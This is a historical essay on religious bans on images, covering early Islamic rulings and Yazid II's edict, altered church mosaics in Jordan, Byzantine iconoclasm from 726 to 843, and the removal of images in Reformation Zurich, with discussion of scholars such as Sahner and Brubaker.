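### Pictures in bathhouses

In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, the theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) lists pictures of animals at the door or inside a public bath among the common wrongs of his day. He writes that anyone who enters and can remove them must do so. If they are too high to reach, the visitor should go to another bath unless he has no choice. Spoiling the face is enough, and he may leave trees and other patterns alone.

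Unlike Rabban Gamliel in the bath of Aphrodite, al-Ghazali did not accept ornament as an excuse, though he tolerated pictures on cushions, carpets and plates. He was strict about solid objects, and wanted people to break the bird-shaped tops of incense burners and the toy animals that traders sold to children at festivals. His ruling on toy animals is hard to reconcile with the story of Aisha's winged horse.

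His rule on baths had precedents. Sahner reports that the caliph Umar II, who ruled from 717 to 720, had a picture removed from a bathhouse, saying "If only I could find out who painted it", and that he would have had the man beaten. In the ninth century a student asked Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founder of the Hanbali school, whether he could scratch the head off a picture in a bath, and Ibn Hanbal said yes. Both stories also show that Muslims had pictures in their baths.

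Enforcement of this kind depends on individuals who care enough to act. The owner of the bath could commission another picture the next week.

### The edict of Yazid II

The Umayyad caliph Yazid II, who ruled an empire based in Damascus from 720 to 724, tried to ban images throughout his realm and ordered their destruction. The text of his edict is lost. Sahner knows of no other Muslim ruler before modern times who banned images so comprehensively.

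Several historians have, with some reason, dismissed the edict as fiction or thought that later writers exaggerated it. The best-known accounts are Greek and come from defenders of icons who wanted to blame a foreign source for the Byzantine emperors' campaign against icons. In these accounts, a Jewish magician promises Yazid thirty or forty more years in power if he destroys images. The major Muslim chronicles do not mention the edict.

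But Sahner shows that the evidence for the edict is much wider than this. Syriac and Armenian Christians under Muslim rule recorded it, though they had little interest in Byzantine quarrels. Muslim writers in Egypt recorded it too, because Egypt lost a famous marble statue of a woman to it, which stood in a bath that a governor had built for his son. At a church council in 787, straight after a speech on the subject, a bishop from Messina said that he had been a child in Syria when the caliph destroyed the images. So many unconnected reports are hard to explain if there was no edict.

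Signes Codoñer (2023), in *Una fuente ignorada de ca. 750 sobre la destrucción de imágenes*, adds a source from about 750 that earlier scholars had overlooked, on the destruction of images under both Umar II and Yazid. He suggests that its author took the report from a lost Umayyad text. This source would be about 25 years closer to the events than the oldest one in Sahner's survey, a Syriac chronicle from about 775.

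Most scholars have dated Yazid's edict to 721, relying mainly on the speech at the council of 787. Sahner prefers 723, as the Syriac chronicle of about 775 and an early Egyptian Muslim writer imply. If he is right, the edict lasted a year or less, because Yazid died in January 724 and his successor Hisham revoked it. That would help explain why the main Muslim chronicles ignored the edict, and it fits the lack of any report from Iraq or Iran.

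Yazid's motive is unclear. The edict came during a run of new restrictions on Christians, who according to various chronicles could no longer testify against Muslims or raise their voices in prayer. It also came soon after the hundredth year of the Islamic calendar, when some Muslims expected the end of the world. Sahner leans toward a third explanation, that Muslims were praying in churches and Yazid wanted the images out of their sight. Yazid does not seem to have disliked images in general, since a palace that he or his son built at al-Qastal, in what is now Jordan, has mosaics of lions, leopards, bulls and gazelles.

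### The altered church floors

The best physical evidence that anyone obeyed Yazid comes from the mosaic floors of churches in Jordan and Palestine. During the eighth century, somebody removed the images of people and animals from many of them. Schick (1999), in *The Image Destroyers*, calls this "a gentle destruction". Whoever did it usually lifted out the small coloured tiles, scrambled them and set them back, which left a blur in place of the figure but kept the floor intact.

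At Ma'in, near Madaba, a mosaicist changed an image of an ox into one of a tree. The change closely matches Gabriel's instruction to the Prophet to make images like trees, although the mosaic was in a church.

Counts of altered floors vary. Susanna Ognibene's study of one church, *Umm al-Rasas* (2002), lists 150 mosaics with figures in the region, of which 57, or 38 percent, were altered. *Islamic Sources and the Iconoclasm Reinterpretation* (2011) gives a similar share, more than a third of the churches built in Jordan in the early Islamic period. Sahner, however, writes of more than 150 damaged mosaics, which may be the total number with figures rather than the number altered. Schick says the damage affected almost every church with such floors, and according to a caption to his article from the Biblical Archaeology Society, only three churches in Palestine escaped. Part of the difference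 may come from counting churches in some cases and separate mosaics in others, but by any of these counts dozens of congregations lost figures from their floors.

Nearly everyone who has studied the floors now thinks that Christians made the changes. Whoever made them reset the tiles, which a hostile raiding party would not have done. At Massuh, in Jordan, the person who scrambled one figure put a cross in its place, which a Muslim is unlikely to have done. According to one Greek account of Yazid's edict, no Christian took part in the destruction, but its author had an obvious motive for saying so.

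Scholars disagree about why Christians altered the floors. Schick thinks they acted under pressure. According to Janse's review of Schick's *The Christian Communities of Palestine from Byzantine to Islamic Rule*, Schick argues that Christians may have responded to Yazid's edict by altering the floors themselves, before someone else did it less carefully, and to deflect criticism from Muslims and Jews.

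Sahner makes the fullest case for a link with Yazid's edict. The damaged floors cluster in north-western Jordan, where Yazid spent much of his life, and apart from one church in northern Syria there are none in what is now Syria or Lebanon. Three of the churches have figured floors laid between 717 and 720, just before or at the start of his reign, so the damage came later. The people who altered the floors removed images of living beings, which several sources say Yazid banned, and left plants, towns and crosses alone.

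The dates show only that the damage came after 717, so it may not have happened in 723. In 722 a church at Dayr al-Adas, south-west of Damascus, laid a floor showing hunters and a camel driver, and nobody damaged it. Sahner notes that most new church floors in the following decades had no figures, although Hisham had revoked the edict. In 756 the church of Saint Stephen at Umm al-Rasas paved its sanctuary with a purely geometric design, and the donors put their names on it. The edict had lapsed thirty years earlier, so it cannot have forced them to leave out figures.

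In *Rethinking Palestinian Iconoclasm* (2017), Daniel Reynolds argues that the alterations came out of a debate among Chalcedonian Christians, who accepted the same church council as Constantinople, and were meant to reinforce the primacy of sacred images. Schick's observation that holy figures survived supports him. If Christians had wanted only to satisfy a Muslim ruler, they might have been expected to remove images of Christ and the saints before images of birds.

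However, Byzantine opposition to icons does not explain why Palestinian Christians objected to pictures of birds, because the Byzantines attacked images of holy figures and left ordinary animals alone. Sahner mentions some earlier clergy who had complained about worldly pictures in churches, and their complaints may have been part of the background. But a distinction between things with a soul and things without one looks much more like the Islamic rule. It seems most likely that local Christians made the changes for their own reasons, in a society where Muslims had made pictures of animals look improper, and that Yazid's edict prompted some of the changes.

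Ognibene suggests a more practical reason, that congregations altered their floors so that Muslims could pray in the churches. A reviewer of *Umm al-Rasas* found this intriguing but could not yet accept it. Sahner acknowledges that none of the damaged churches has the movable prayer niche found in some buildings that Christians and Muslims both used.

At Ayn al-Kanisa, near Mount Nebo, somebody removed the figures from a congregation's sixth-century floor. After a fire, the congregation laid a new floor in about 762 and included figures again, among them a phoenix.

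### Palaces and painted books

Muslim rulers had many pictures and statues of living beings. The walls of Qusayr Amra, an eighth-century bathhouse in the Jordanian desert, have paintings of voluptuous women, and Khirbat al-Mafjar, a palace near Jericho, had statues of women. A statue of a horseman is said to have stood on the green dome of the caliph's palace in Baghdad. A statue even stood in the courtyard of the great mosque at Wasit, in Iraq, and by one report it spouted water from its breasts.

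The Wasit statue was unusual, because Muslims mostly kept figures out of mosques. The builders of Mshatta, another palace in Jordan, carved small animals among the foliage on the façade, but not where the wall backed onto the mosque. Flood confirms the general pattern for later centuries, with some exceptions in medieval Anatolia and elsewhere. The rule worked well if its purpose was to keep figures away from prayer, but not if it was to stop people from making them.

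Figures were the exception in early Islamic art, and Sahner warns against concluding from the palaces that they were common. He distinguishes avoiding figures, which most Muslim artists seem to have done, from destroying them, which was rare.

Pictures of people became much more common in the eastern Islamic world from the eleventh century, and painters there eventually depicted the Prophet. Meyer and Stordalen's volume reproduces a scene from a world history made at Tabriz, Iran, in 1307–8, in which a Christian monk recognises the young Muhammad as a prophet. Later artists often veiled his face. An Iranian painting of 1570–1 shows Muhammad kneeling before God. The painter still avoided giving God a body and represented him as a large bundle of flames.

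The Ottoman sultan Murad III commissioned a life of the Prophet with hundreds of paintings in the 1590s. At about the same time, Madhu Khanazad, a painter at the Mughal court in India, painted Plato putting animals to sleep with music. The Mughal emperor Akbar accepted the premise of the hadith about breathing life into pictures, that only God gives life, but saw it as a reason to paint. According to his court historian Abu'l-Fazl, he said that a painter who draws a living thing limb by limb must notice that he cannot give it life, and so is driven to think of God, who can.

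Firuz Shah Tughluq, sultan of Delhi from 1351 to 1388, was stricter. He wrote that he had ordered figures removed from saddles, cups, tents, curtains and chairs, and from the doors and walls of palaces. Most of these had belonged to earlier Muslim rulers. Flood notes that archaeologists have found evidence of smashed pottery with figures on it in the sultan's palace, and that writers of the time describe gardens and trees replacing the forbidden pictures. He could enforce this order because it mostly covered his own palaces and their contents. The need for it also shows how little effect the rule had had on the people who lived there before him.

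### A line across the neck

Flood argues that Muslims who objected to a picture usually altered it just enough to make it lawful, rather than destroying it. Written accounts of destruction can also mislead. In 1528 Babur, the first Mughal emperor, wrote that he had ordered the destruction of some huge naked statues of Jain holy men near Gwalior, in India. His men only removed the heads, which were later replaced in stucco.

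Painted figures are harder to behead than statues, so one solution was to draw a line across the throat. Someone did this to the people in a thirteenth-century Iraqi copy of the *Maqamat*, a collection of comic tales, which is now in Saint Petersburg. The line was quick to draw and left the rest of the painting intact, so the owner could keep an expensive book and still follow the hadith about cutting off the heads of images.

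The purpose of the line is less clear. It may have been a sign that the figure had never been alive, or a way to stop it from coming alive, which would mean that people thought pictures had a good deal of power. Flood leans somewhat towards the second explanation, because people who defaced pictures concentrated on the eyes, nose and head, where rulers also marked shame and disloyalty on living people. But Christians and French revolutionaries attacked the same parts of images, so the practice cannot have come from the hadith alone. It also did not always meet the jurists' standards. By Ibn Qudama's test, for example, scraping out the eyes was not enough, because an animal can live without them.

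The Ottoman traveller Evliya Çelebi described a man who defaced an illustrated copy of the *Shah-Nama*, the Persian Book of Kings, in 1655 because he believed that painting was forbidden. A pasha was auctioning fine goods at Bitlis, in eastern Anatolia, and let bidders look them over in their tents overnight. The man borrowed the book, scraped out the figures' eyes with a knife, drew lines across their throats and rubbed out faces with his spit. When the auctioneer opened the book the next day, he appealed to the crowd as "People of Muhammed" to look at what the man had done. The crowd did not take the man's side, and he was lashed and stoned for it.

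## Byzantine iconoclasm, 726 to 843

The Byzantine Empire, the Greek-speaking continuation of the Roman Empire, banned icons twice, from 754 to 787 and from 815 to 843. An icon is a picture of Christ, his mother Mary or a saint, usually painted on a wooden panel. Byzantines bowed to icons, kissed them, and burned lamps and incense in front of them. Brubaker (2012), in *Inventing Byzantine Iconoclasm*, argues that these habits were fairly new. People did not widely believe until the late seventh century that a saint was really present in a portrait, so that they could speak to St George by speaking to his picture.

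### How the bans came and went

Older histories say that Emperor Leo III started the dispute in 726 or 730 by taking down an icon of Christ from the main gate of his palace in Constantinople. Some Greek writers blamed the caliph Yazid's edict for giving him the idea. Brubaker thinks the gate story is almost certainly fiction. Its two earliest versions date from about eighty years later and disagree about who resisted. In one, a group of honourable women knock the emperor's officer off his ladder and kill him. In the other, by an aristocratic monk, most of those who suffer for defending the icon are prominent and well born.

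Better evidence comes from three letters by Germanos, who headed the church in Constantinople as patriarch until 730. They concern two provincial bishops. One refused to bow to images because he thought only God deserved it, and the other removed the icons from his church. Germanos reminded the second bishop that Emperor Leo and his son had put up a picture of apostles and prophets in front of the palace. Germanos may have been flattering Leo, but it would have been odd to write this about an emperor known to oppose icons.

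Leo's son, Constantine V, was certainly an iconoclast. In 754 he gathered 338 bishops in his palace at Hieria, across the water from Constantinople, and they banned icons. Empress Irene, who ruled on behalf of her young son, reversed the ban through a council at Nicaea in 787. Soldiers loyal to Constantine's memory had helped break up her first attempt the year before.

Leo V revived the ban in 815, after heavy defeats by the Bulgars. Vasilief's *A History of the Byzantine Empire* quotes a source in which Leo says that the emperors who worshipped images had died in exile or in battle, while those who did not had died naturally and still in office. The second ban lasted until 843, when Theodora, the widow of the last iconoclast emperor, Theophilos, agreed to restore icons provided that the church did not condemn her husband.

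Most bishops followed the emperor each time. The great majority of those at Nicaea had supported the first ban and had to renounce it before the council.

Hieria and Nicaea each claimed to be the seventh ecumenical council, a status that would make its decisions binding on the whole church. According to a letter from the Vatican (1987), Nicaea denied Hieria the title because neither the pope nor the bishops around him had taken part.

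### The painter's dilemma

By 754 the church had long taught that Christ is one person with two natures, divine and human, which nobody may mix or separate. It had condemned the Monophysites for mixing them and the Nestorians for separating them. The bishops at Hieria used this doctrine against painters. Their doctrinal definition survives because the council of 787 quoted it to refute it. An English abridgement is in Medieval Sourcebook's *Iconoclastic Council, 754*.

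The bishops objected to a painter calling his picture of a man Christ, because the name means someone who is both God and man. If the picture shows both, they argued, the painter has tried to confine God, who cannot be depicted, within an outline, and has mixed the two natures like a Monophysite. If the painter says he has shown only the flesh, which people saw and touched, he has separated it from God and made it a person of its own, like a Nestorian. They added that this would bring a fourth person into the Trinity.

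The argument was clever because it relied on a doctrine that the defenders of icons also accepted. But it may prove too much. If showing only the visible part of Christ divides him, then the people who met Jesus in Galilee also divided him by looking at him, because they saw a man's face and not his divinity.

The dilemma also doesn't apply to pictures of Mary and the saints, who had only one nature. The bishops admitted this and offered two other, weaker reasons. The first, which is hardly an argument, was that nobody would need the other pictures once those of Christ were removed. The second was that the saints were alive with God, so portraying them in dead matter, by an art that pagans had invented, insulted them.

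The bishops at Hieria allowed one image of Christ, the bread and wine of the Eucharist. Constantine V had argued before the council that a true image must share the substance of what it shows. A painting of a man cannot, because it is made of wood and wax. But the bishops held that the Holy Spirit makes the consecrated bread divine, so that it becomes Christ's body. They added that Christ chose bread because it does not have a human shape and so would not lead to idolatry.

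On this view, a loaf can be a true image of Christ without looking anything like a man, and even the most accurate portrait of him is false. Resemblance does not matter, which makes this approach very different from that of the rabbis and Muslim jurists who asked whether a figure had all its limbs or could live without its head.

Brubaker sees control over people's access to God as a further motive for Hieria's theology. Anyone can pray to an icon at home, but only a priest can consecrate bread, so a church that accepted only the Eucharist would make people depend on its priests.

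### Three replies

John of Damascus, a monk who lived under Muslim rule and so beyond the emperor's reach, wrote three treatises defending images. He argued that the commandment against images made sense when God had no body and nobody could know what to draw. But once God became a man, John said, people saw him, and painters could show what they had seen. When critics objected that icons were mere matter, John replied that God himself had taken on matter to save people. The Council of Hieria cursed him by name and accused him of "Saracen opinions", meaning Muslim ones. Defenders of icons used the same insult against Leo III.

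The council at Nicaea in 787 repeated the argument that people can depict what they can see, and said that refusing to portray Christ meant denying that he had lived on earth as a man. It also appealed to tradition, stating in its decree (Medieval Sourcebook, *Decree of Second Council of Nicea, 787*) that it was adding nothing and taking nothing away. Brubaker considers this not strictly correct, because icon veneration had been widespread for only about a century.

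Neither reply fully answers the dilemma. A bishop from Hieria could agree that people had seen Christ's face and still say that painting only the face separates it from God. Erismann (2023) argues that the renewed ban of 815 made defenders of icons reconsider Nicaea's answer, which had relied only on tradition and quotations from early Christian writers.

Theodore the Studite, abbot of the Stoudios monastery in Constantinople, answered more directly that a portrait shows a person, not a nature. A picture of Peter shows Peter, by the features that distinguish him from other men, rather than his soul or human nature in general. Theodore held that Christ is one person with two natures, so a picture of his face shows that one person. Since it does not depict either nature, it neither confines his divinity nor separates it from his humanity.

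Theodore also rejected Constantine's definition of an image. He held that an icon shares the likeness of the person it shows but not the substance. An icon that shared Christ's substance would be a second Christ, not an image of him. Theodore's view seems to me closer to what people ordinarily mean by a picture, though it does not settle whether anyone should bow to one.

### Veneration and worship

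The council at Nicaea answered that question by dividing honour into two kinds. People could give icons *proskynesis*, the respectful bowing they also gave to emperors, but they owed *latreia*, true worship, to God alone. John of Damascus had already pointed out that people in the Bible bow to other people without worshipping them, as Abraham does to the men who sell him a tomb. The council added that honour given to an image passes to the person it shows.

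The distinction is reasonable in itself. A mother who kisses a letter from her son is showing love for him, not for the paper. The iconoclasts themselves honoured the cross, which is only wood or metal, and Nicaea's decree compares icons with the cross and the book of the Gospels.

The difference is much harder to see in what people did. The decree allowed incense and lights as well as bowing, and people had also offered incense to pagan gods. Rabban Gamliel could point to the disrespect that bathers showed the statue of Aphrodite. The defenders of icons had no such evidence, because people treated icons with great respect. Their case depended on what a worshipper meant, which no one could tell from watching her bow and light a lamp.

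Perhaps the one visible difference was that Christians offered the Eucharist to God and not to a picture. But in 824 Emperor Michael II complained that some priests scraped paint from icons into the communion wine, and that others put the bread in the hands of an image for people to take. He also complained that people wrapped icons in cloth and used them as godparents for their children.

Michael had reasons to make the other side look foolish, but Theodore the Studite himself confirms the complaint about godparents. Brubaker quotes a letter in which Theodore praises a court official for choosing an icon of St Demetrios as his son's godfather, and says that the saint "was spiritually present in his own image and so received the infant". In his theological works Theodore carefully distinguished the picture from the saint, but here he came close to treating them as the same. Brubaker thinks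 Byzantines held both views at once, the first in theology and the second in daily life.

The council at Nicaea required Christians to venerate images, and it cursed anyone who would not salute them or who called them idols. Even Christians who had stayed out of the dispute, neither breaking icons nor bowing to them, were now heretics.

### From banning pictures to moving them

The Council of Hieria banned every likeness "made out of any material and colour whatever". The ban applied to anyone who made icons, venerated them, put them up in a church or house, or owned them in secret. The council ordered that clergy who broke the ban be deposed, and that monks and laymen be cursed and tried in the secular courts.

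But the same definition protected a good deal of church property. Priests needed the consent of the patriarch and the emperor to alter holy vessels, vestments or altar cloths because they had figures on them, so a silver cup with an apostle on it could stay in use. It also barred officials from robbing churches on the pretext of destroying images, "as some have done in former times".

The council of 815 confirmed the decisions made at Hieria in 754 but declined to call icons idols, because there are degrees of evil. It called icons useless and condemned the candles, lamps and incense offered to them. It also blamed Irene's restoration of icons on "female simplicity". Like Hieria, it defined a true image, but its definition was a good Christian in whose heart Christ lived. Some historians regard the second ban as more tolerant for these reasons. Vasilief reports the opposing view that it was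 no milder, only less thought out.

Michael II described a narrower policy in his letter of 824 to Louis the Pious, the Frankish emperor. He wrote that the authorities had removed pictures that hung low because simple people lit candles to them, and had left the higher ones in place because nobody could reach them to venerate them.

By then the ban depended less on what an image showed and more on how people used it. Two identical pictures of St George could be treated differently depending on how high they hung. Michael was worried about people kissing pictures and lighting candles to them, so he considered high ones safe. Al-Nawawi's rule about placement worked in the opposite direction, because he considered a wall a place of honour for a picture.

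The rule was simple to apply, since an inspector only had to see how high a picture hung, but it could not stop a worshipper from looking up and praying. The letter may make the policy sound gentler than it was, because Michael wanted Louis to help him win over the pope, and Louis ruled people who kept pictures in their churches.

### What happened to the images

There is little physical evidence of destruction. In a council hall next to Hagia Sophia, the cathedral of Constantinople, workmen replaced mosaic busts of saints with crosses and removed the saints' names. Brubaker connects this work with repairs by the patriarch Niketas in the late 760s, at least twelve years after the Council of Hieria. The delay suggests that the authorities changed images when they were already repairing a building, rather than sending out teams to find them.

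The other clear case is a church at Nicaea, where a cross replaced what was probably a picture of Mary with the infant Jesus. Later another picture of Mary replaced the cross. The church burned down in 1922, but photographs show the faint outline of the cross around her.

A cross alone does not prove that a church had iconoclast patrons. Hagia Sophia had crosses in its sixth-century decoration, and Irene and her son put one in the mosaics they commissioned at Thessaloniki, which may date from before or after the council of 787. The two altered sites are stronger evidence because at each, someone disturbed an earlier picture to make room for the cross.

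Written sources describe far more damage. In her book, Brubaker draws on her longer study with the historian John Haldon to argue that the winners greatly exaggerated the damage. After 843, the winners destroyed most of the iconoclasts' writings and rewrote much of what remained. One of their main accounts of Constantine V is the *Life* of Stephen the Younger, a monk whom Constantine executed. Its author wrote in the first decade of the ninth century, about forty years after Stephen's death, and wanted to discredit the emperor.

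According to the *Life*, Constantine replaced the Christian paintings in the church at Blachernai, in Constantinople, with secular scenes. Two hostile or independent sources support a much milder story. The patriarch Nikephoros, who also hated Constantine, mentions only that an icon of Mary was covered, and an eleventh-century historian reports that people uncovered it in 1031 and found it undamaged.

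The reason for Stephen's death is also unclear. The *Life* presents him as a martyr for icons, but the chronicler Theophanes, who admired him, links him with court officials whom Constantine executed for treason in the mid-760s. The plot involved nineteen officials and the patriarch, whom Constantine had presented to the bishops at the end of the council of 754. Since the patriarch was an iconoclast, the plot was probably not mainly about icons. Still, rulers often call religious opponents traitors, and Stephen may have been both an opponent and a traitor.

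Older historians largely believed the stories of persecution. Adolf von Harnack, whom Medieval Sourcebook quotes, described imperial police storming churches and relics being thrown into the sea. Others repeated the story that Constantine had made monks parade through the racecourse hand in hand with women while the crowd spat at them. Brubaker replies that Constantine founded or endowed some monasteries, that several monks were close to him, and that the Council of Hieria had praised monks as living images. Constantine's attacks on particular monasteries seem to have followed the treason plot and ended within about seven years.

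Theophilos punished opponents more openly from 833. He is said to have had insulting verses tattooed on the faces of two brothers, Theodore and Theophanes, later known as the Graptoi, or "marked with writing". The details come from a saint's life, which is not the most reliable kind of source, but the nickname seems unlikely to have been invented. Theophilos was inconsistent, though. Methodios, a monk who defended icons, had been flogged and imprisoned in a tomb under Michael II, as Vasilief recounts. Theophilos brought him to live in the palace, where the two men argued.

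Here too, artists kept working during the bans. Constantine V rebuilt the church of Hagia Eirene with a huge cross in gold and silver mosaic. In the 750s, painters in Constantinople illustrated a set of astronomical tables with the signs of the zodiac and the Sun in his chariot, the same subject as the synagogue floor at Beth Alpha. Older religious pictures also survived, including those in the church of St Demetrios at Thessaloniki.

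Brubaker and Haldon make a convincing case that many of the famous stories are unreliable, but it is harder to show that the iconoclasts destroyed little. Brubaker cites the Council of Hieria's clause on church property as evidence against vandalism, but that clause covers vessels and cloths, while the main rule orders the removal of every painted likeness. Wooden panels could also be burned without leaving marks on church walls. Most surviving icons from before the bans are in a monastery on Mount Sinai, which was under Muslim rule and beyond the emperor's reach. This may mean that icons elsewhere were destroyed, but Sinai's dryness and remoteness could also explain why its icons survived, and Constantinople later lost much of its art in other ways.

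Brubaker estimates that the authorities actively persecuted defenders of icons in about thirty years. That is roughly half of the approximately sixty-one years that the two bans lasted.

### The Franks in the middle

In western Europe, the Franks rejected both Hieria's ban and Nicaea's rule that everyone must venerate icons. Their king, Charlemagne, received a Latin translation of Nicaea's proceedings that used a word for adoration where the Greek had *proskynesis*, which obscured the council's central distinction. His theologians wrote objections, which Pope Hadrian rejected. Charlemagne then ordered a longer reply, written mainly by Theodulf, later bishop of Orléans. Historians call it the *Opus Caroli Regis* or *Libri Carolini*, the books of Charles.

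Theodulf held that pictures are useful for reminding people of sacred events and for teaching those who cannot read, as Pope Gregory the Great had said around 600. He concluded that Christians should neither destroy pictures nor bow to them. He ridiculed the idea that a saint was present in a picture, and called it a recent invention. A synod at Frankfurt took the same position in 794. Brubaker thinks Theodulf's book mattered to only a few intellectuals at the time, though Protestants reused its arguments in the sixteenth century.

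Theodulf was comfortable with some religious images. The mosaic above the altar in his own chapel at Germigny-des-Prés, where he said mass in 806, has no portrait of Christ, but it does show the ark of the covenant with its cherubim, which God had ordered the Israelites to make.

The Frankish position regulated how people used images, and it depended on people looking at pictures without venerating them. Claudius, whom Louis the Pious made bishop of Turin in 816, did not believe they would. He writes, in a text on Fordham's history site, that he found all the churches there "filled with sordid images", and he took the images down. Defenders of the practice said that people were only venerating the saints, and Claudius answered that these people had kept their idols and changed the names.

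### Icons after 843

No emperor revived the ban after images were restored in 843. The church condemned five more iconoclasts in 869, so some opposition remained. The Orthodox still celebrate the restoration on the first Sunday of Lent.

Icons became more numerous and more expensive. Craftsmen made them in ivory, enamel and precious metal, and icons eventually covered the screen between the altar and the congregation. Painters also adopted stricter conventions, giving each saint a standard face so that worshippers could recognise St George, for example, at once. People stopped wearing holy figures on their clothes, where the images could be dragged through mud.

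Brubaker concludes that the iconoclasts brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Ordinary people had begun to venerate icons with little guidance from the church, and the attack on the practice forced theologians to defend it and then to require it. Icons might have spread anyway, since they were already popular before 754, but the official duty to honour them resulted directly from the dispute.

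The Council of Hieria had complained about the "evil custom of assigning names to the images", arguing that no prayer existed to make a painted board holy. But after 843, painters put a name beside almost every saint.

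## Image removal in the continental Reformation, 1521 to 1585

Around 1500, churches in western Europe were full of carved and painted saints. People knelt to them, dressed them in velvet and left wax models of arms, eyes or cows beside them in thanks for help. Like the council at Nicaea in 787, Catholic theologians argued that honour shown to an image passed to the saint. They also repeated Pope Gregory's view that pictures teach people who cannot read. Protestant reformers rejected the veneration of images but disagreed about what to do with the images themselves.

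### Karlstadt and Luther

Andreas Karlstadt was an early ally of Martin Luther at the University of Wittenberg, in Saxony. German History in Documents and Images' *Iconoclasm* describes his radical changes to worship in 1521–22, while Luther was in hiding. His tract against images was printed on 27 January 1522, according to *In the Christian City of Wittenberg* (2003).

Karlstadt argued in *On the Removal of Images* that images in churches broke the first commandment, that images on altars were worse still, and that Christians therefore had to remove both. He answered the claim that honour paid to an image passes to the saint by saying that a man who bows to a prince's marshal for the prince's sake has still bowed to the marshal. He judged people by what they did rather than what they said they meant, and concluded that they loved the statues because they took off their caps to them and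 gave them golden crowns. He also thought images were limited as a way of teaching, since a crucifix could show how Christ hung on the cross but not why.

Andreas Karlstadt wanted the secular authorities to remove images without waiting for the priests, who he said would never begin. The Wittenberg council decided to remove them, to Luther's disappointment.

The obvious objection was that the commandment against images came from the law of Moses, which God gave to the Jews. Karlstadt replied that the same law forbids murder and theft, which Christians still considered wrong. But as Luther later pointed out, Moses also commanded circumcision and rest on Saturdays, and Christians had dropped both. Since all these laws are in the Bible, Karlstadt needed some other way to tell which ones still applied.

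Luther returned to Wittenberg in March 1522 and preached against the hasty removal of images. He thought images were harmless in themselves, but he objected to the belief that paying for one or kneeling to it earned something from God. He argued that if preachers destroyed that belief, people would stop caring about the statues, which could then stay, but that people would keep the idols in their hearts if officials removed the statues first. Some people worship the sun and moon, he said, and nobody tries to pull those out of the sky. LCMS Wyoming District's *Reformation 500* (2025) recounts that he took up the subject again in *Against the Heavenly Prophets*, a treatise against Karlstadt published in two parts in late 1524 and early 1525.

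Luther's approach works only if preaching is enough, and Karlstadt had already given evidence that it might not be. In his tract he admitted that he had grown up venerating images and could not stop fearing them. He knew from the Bible that they had no life or power, yet he was afraid that some "devil's block of wood" would injure him if he tried to burn it. Karlstadt took this fear as a reason to remove images. It could equally support Luther, because a man who fears an object he knows to be powerless may stay afraid after it is gone.

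### Zwingli and Calvin

Huldrych Zwingli, the leading preacher in Zurich, made the rule depend largely on where an image was. Rickard's *Zwingli on Images* reprints the relevant part of Zwingli's *Short Christian Instruction* of 1523. Zwingli wanted no images in churches, because people treat everything in a church as holy. He did not accept that people could keep images there without honouring them, since they would then have no reason to put them on an altar.

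He would tolerate pictures of historical events outside churches, as long as nobody venerated them. Once people began to bow to a picture, it could stay "nowhere on earth", including in private rooms. Flowers, lions' heads and similar ornaments were acceptable anywhere, since nobody would take them for God.

Zwingli had other arguments, which Körner summarises in *Bilder als «Zeichen Gottes»*. One was that richly decorated churches were a scandal while the poor went hungry. Another was that nobody could portray Christ, who was both God and man. The iconoclast bishops at Hieria had made a similar argument in 754.

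John Calvin, who led the church in Geneva from the 1540s, held a similar view. He called painting and sculpture gifts of God and allowed artists to show anything the eye can see, including people and historical events. But he thought the human mind constantly produced idols, so he wanted none of this art in churches. Geneva also locked its churches outside service times, Körner notes, to stop people from practising the old devotions there, which suggests that a church without images could still attract them.

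The best argument against Zwingli and Calvin was the Temple in Jerusalem, which had golden cherubim in its holiest room. Zwingli answered that God would not have ordered such decorations if they had led to idolatry. His answer works well enough for the Temple's flowers and candelabrum, but not for the bronze serpent. God had ordered that too, and Hezekiah still had to destroy it because people worshipped it.

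Catholics objected instead that Christians were not treating the saints as gods. In his reply to Karlstadt, *That One Should Not Remove Images*, Emser said that the saints stood on altars as friends of God and members of his household. The bishop of Constance, whose diocese included Zurich, argued that the Bible banned only pagan images and that Nicaea had approved Christian ones. Zwingli wrote the city's reply, *Christenlich Antwort Bürgermeisters und Rates zu Zürich*.

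### Zurich behind closed doors

Image removal in Zurich began with attacks that the council had not authorised, although the city has a reputation for removing its images in an orderly way. On 1 September 1523 the priest Leo Jud preached against images, and people soon started damaging them. Moger (2001) recounts one incident in which men attacked oil lamps as idols, then sprinkled each other with holy water and swore an oath.

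That same month Klaus Hottinger, a shoemaker, helped take down a large wooden cross at Stadelhofen, just outside the city. The men told the court that they had heard a sermon against images and had given the proceeds from the wood to the poor. Zurich banished Hottinger, and Catholic Lucerne beheaded him in March 1524. Bünter (2024) notes in *Der Zürcher Bildersturm von 1523* that the illustrator of one manuscript gave Hottinger six pictures, more attention than he gave Zwingli.

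On 26 October 1523 the council opened a disputation, a formal public debate, on images and the mass. About 350 priests attended. In December, according to Sattler College, the council told churches to close the hinged panels of their altarpieces and stop carrying images in processions, and it let parishes remove images by majority vote. The council did not yet order a general removal.

Zurich's council ordered the churches cleared of images on 15 June 1524. In *Die Nordostschweiz*, Kamber gives peasants much of the credit, because villages such as Höngg and Zollikon had already thrown out their images, which made it easier for the city to act. The council left the timing to each parish and began on the city's own churches on 20 June.

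Families who had donated images had a limited time to take them home. After that, according to a popular history from Bible Truth Publishers, twelve councillors, three pastors and the city architect went from church to church with masons and carpenters. They locked the doors behind them, took down the crosses, whitewashed the walls and burned the pictures.

Other Swiss cities used much the same procedure, usually within a week or two of the decision. Workmen smashed the stone statues and burned the wooden ones. Councils melted down gold and silver for coins and sold some pieces to Catholic areas. They also sold service books to bookbinders, who used the parchment to cover the councils' account books.

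Philip Schaff writes in his church history (available on CCEL, a Christian digital library) that by 1533 nothing of value remained in the sacristy of the Great Minster, Zurich's main church. Zwingli compared the clearance to an army destroying enemy forts so that the enemy would not be tempted to return.

For the councils this was largely a matter of property and public order. In November 1524 Schaffhausen punished three men for breaking images in a church because the men were neither the donors nor the owners and had no permission. Körner also noticed that Zurich's official documents use the word "images" before 15 June 1524 and consistently use "idols" afterwards.

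Körner counts only four real riots against images in the parts of Switzerland that became Protestant, plus a smaller one in Solothurn, which stayed Catholic. He connects all five with political revolts. The largest was at Ittingen in July 1524, when about 5,000 peasants stormed a monastery. His count leaves out the many small attacks like Hottinger's. It also excludes Bern, where a contemporary chronicler wrote of a "horrible storm". Körner is probably right to exclude Bern, since the chronicler was away during the disputation there and the clearance came immediately after official orders.

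Some people opposed the removal of images even when it was orderly. When country parishes refused to clear their churches, officials sometimes did it for them and charged the parish. In Glarus, Catholics and Protestants could not agree and shared a church, where the Protestants hung cloths over the images during their own services.

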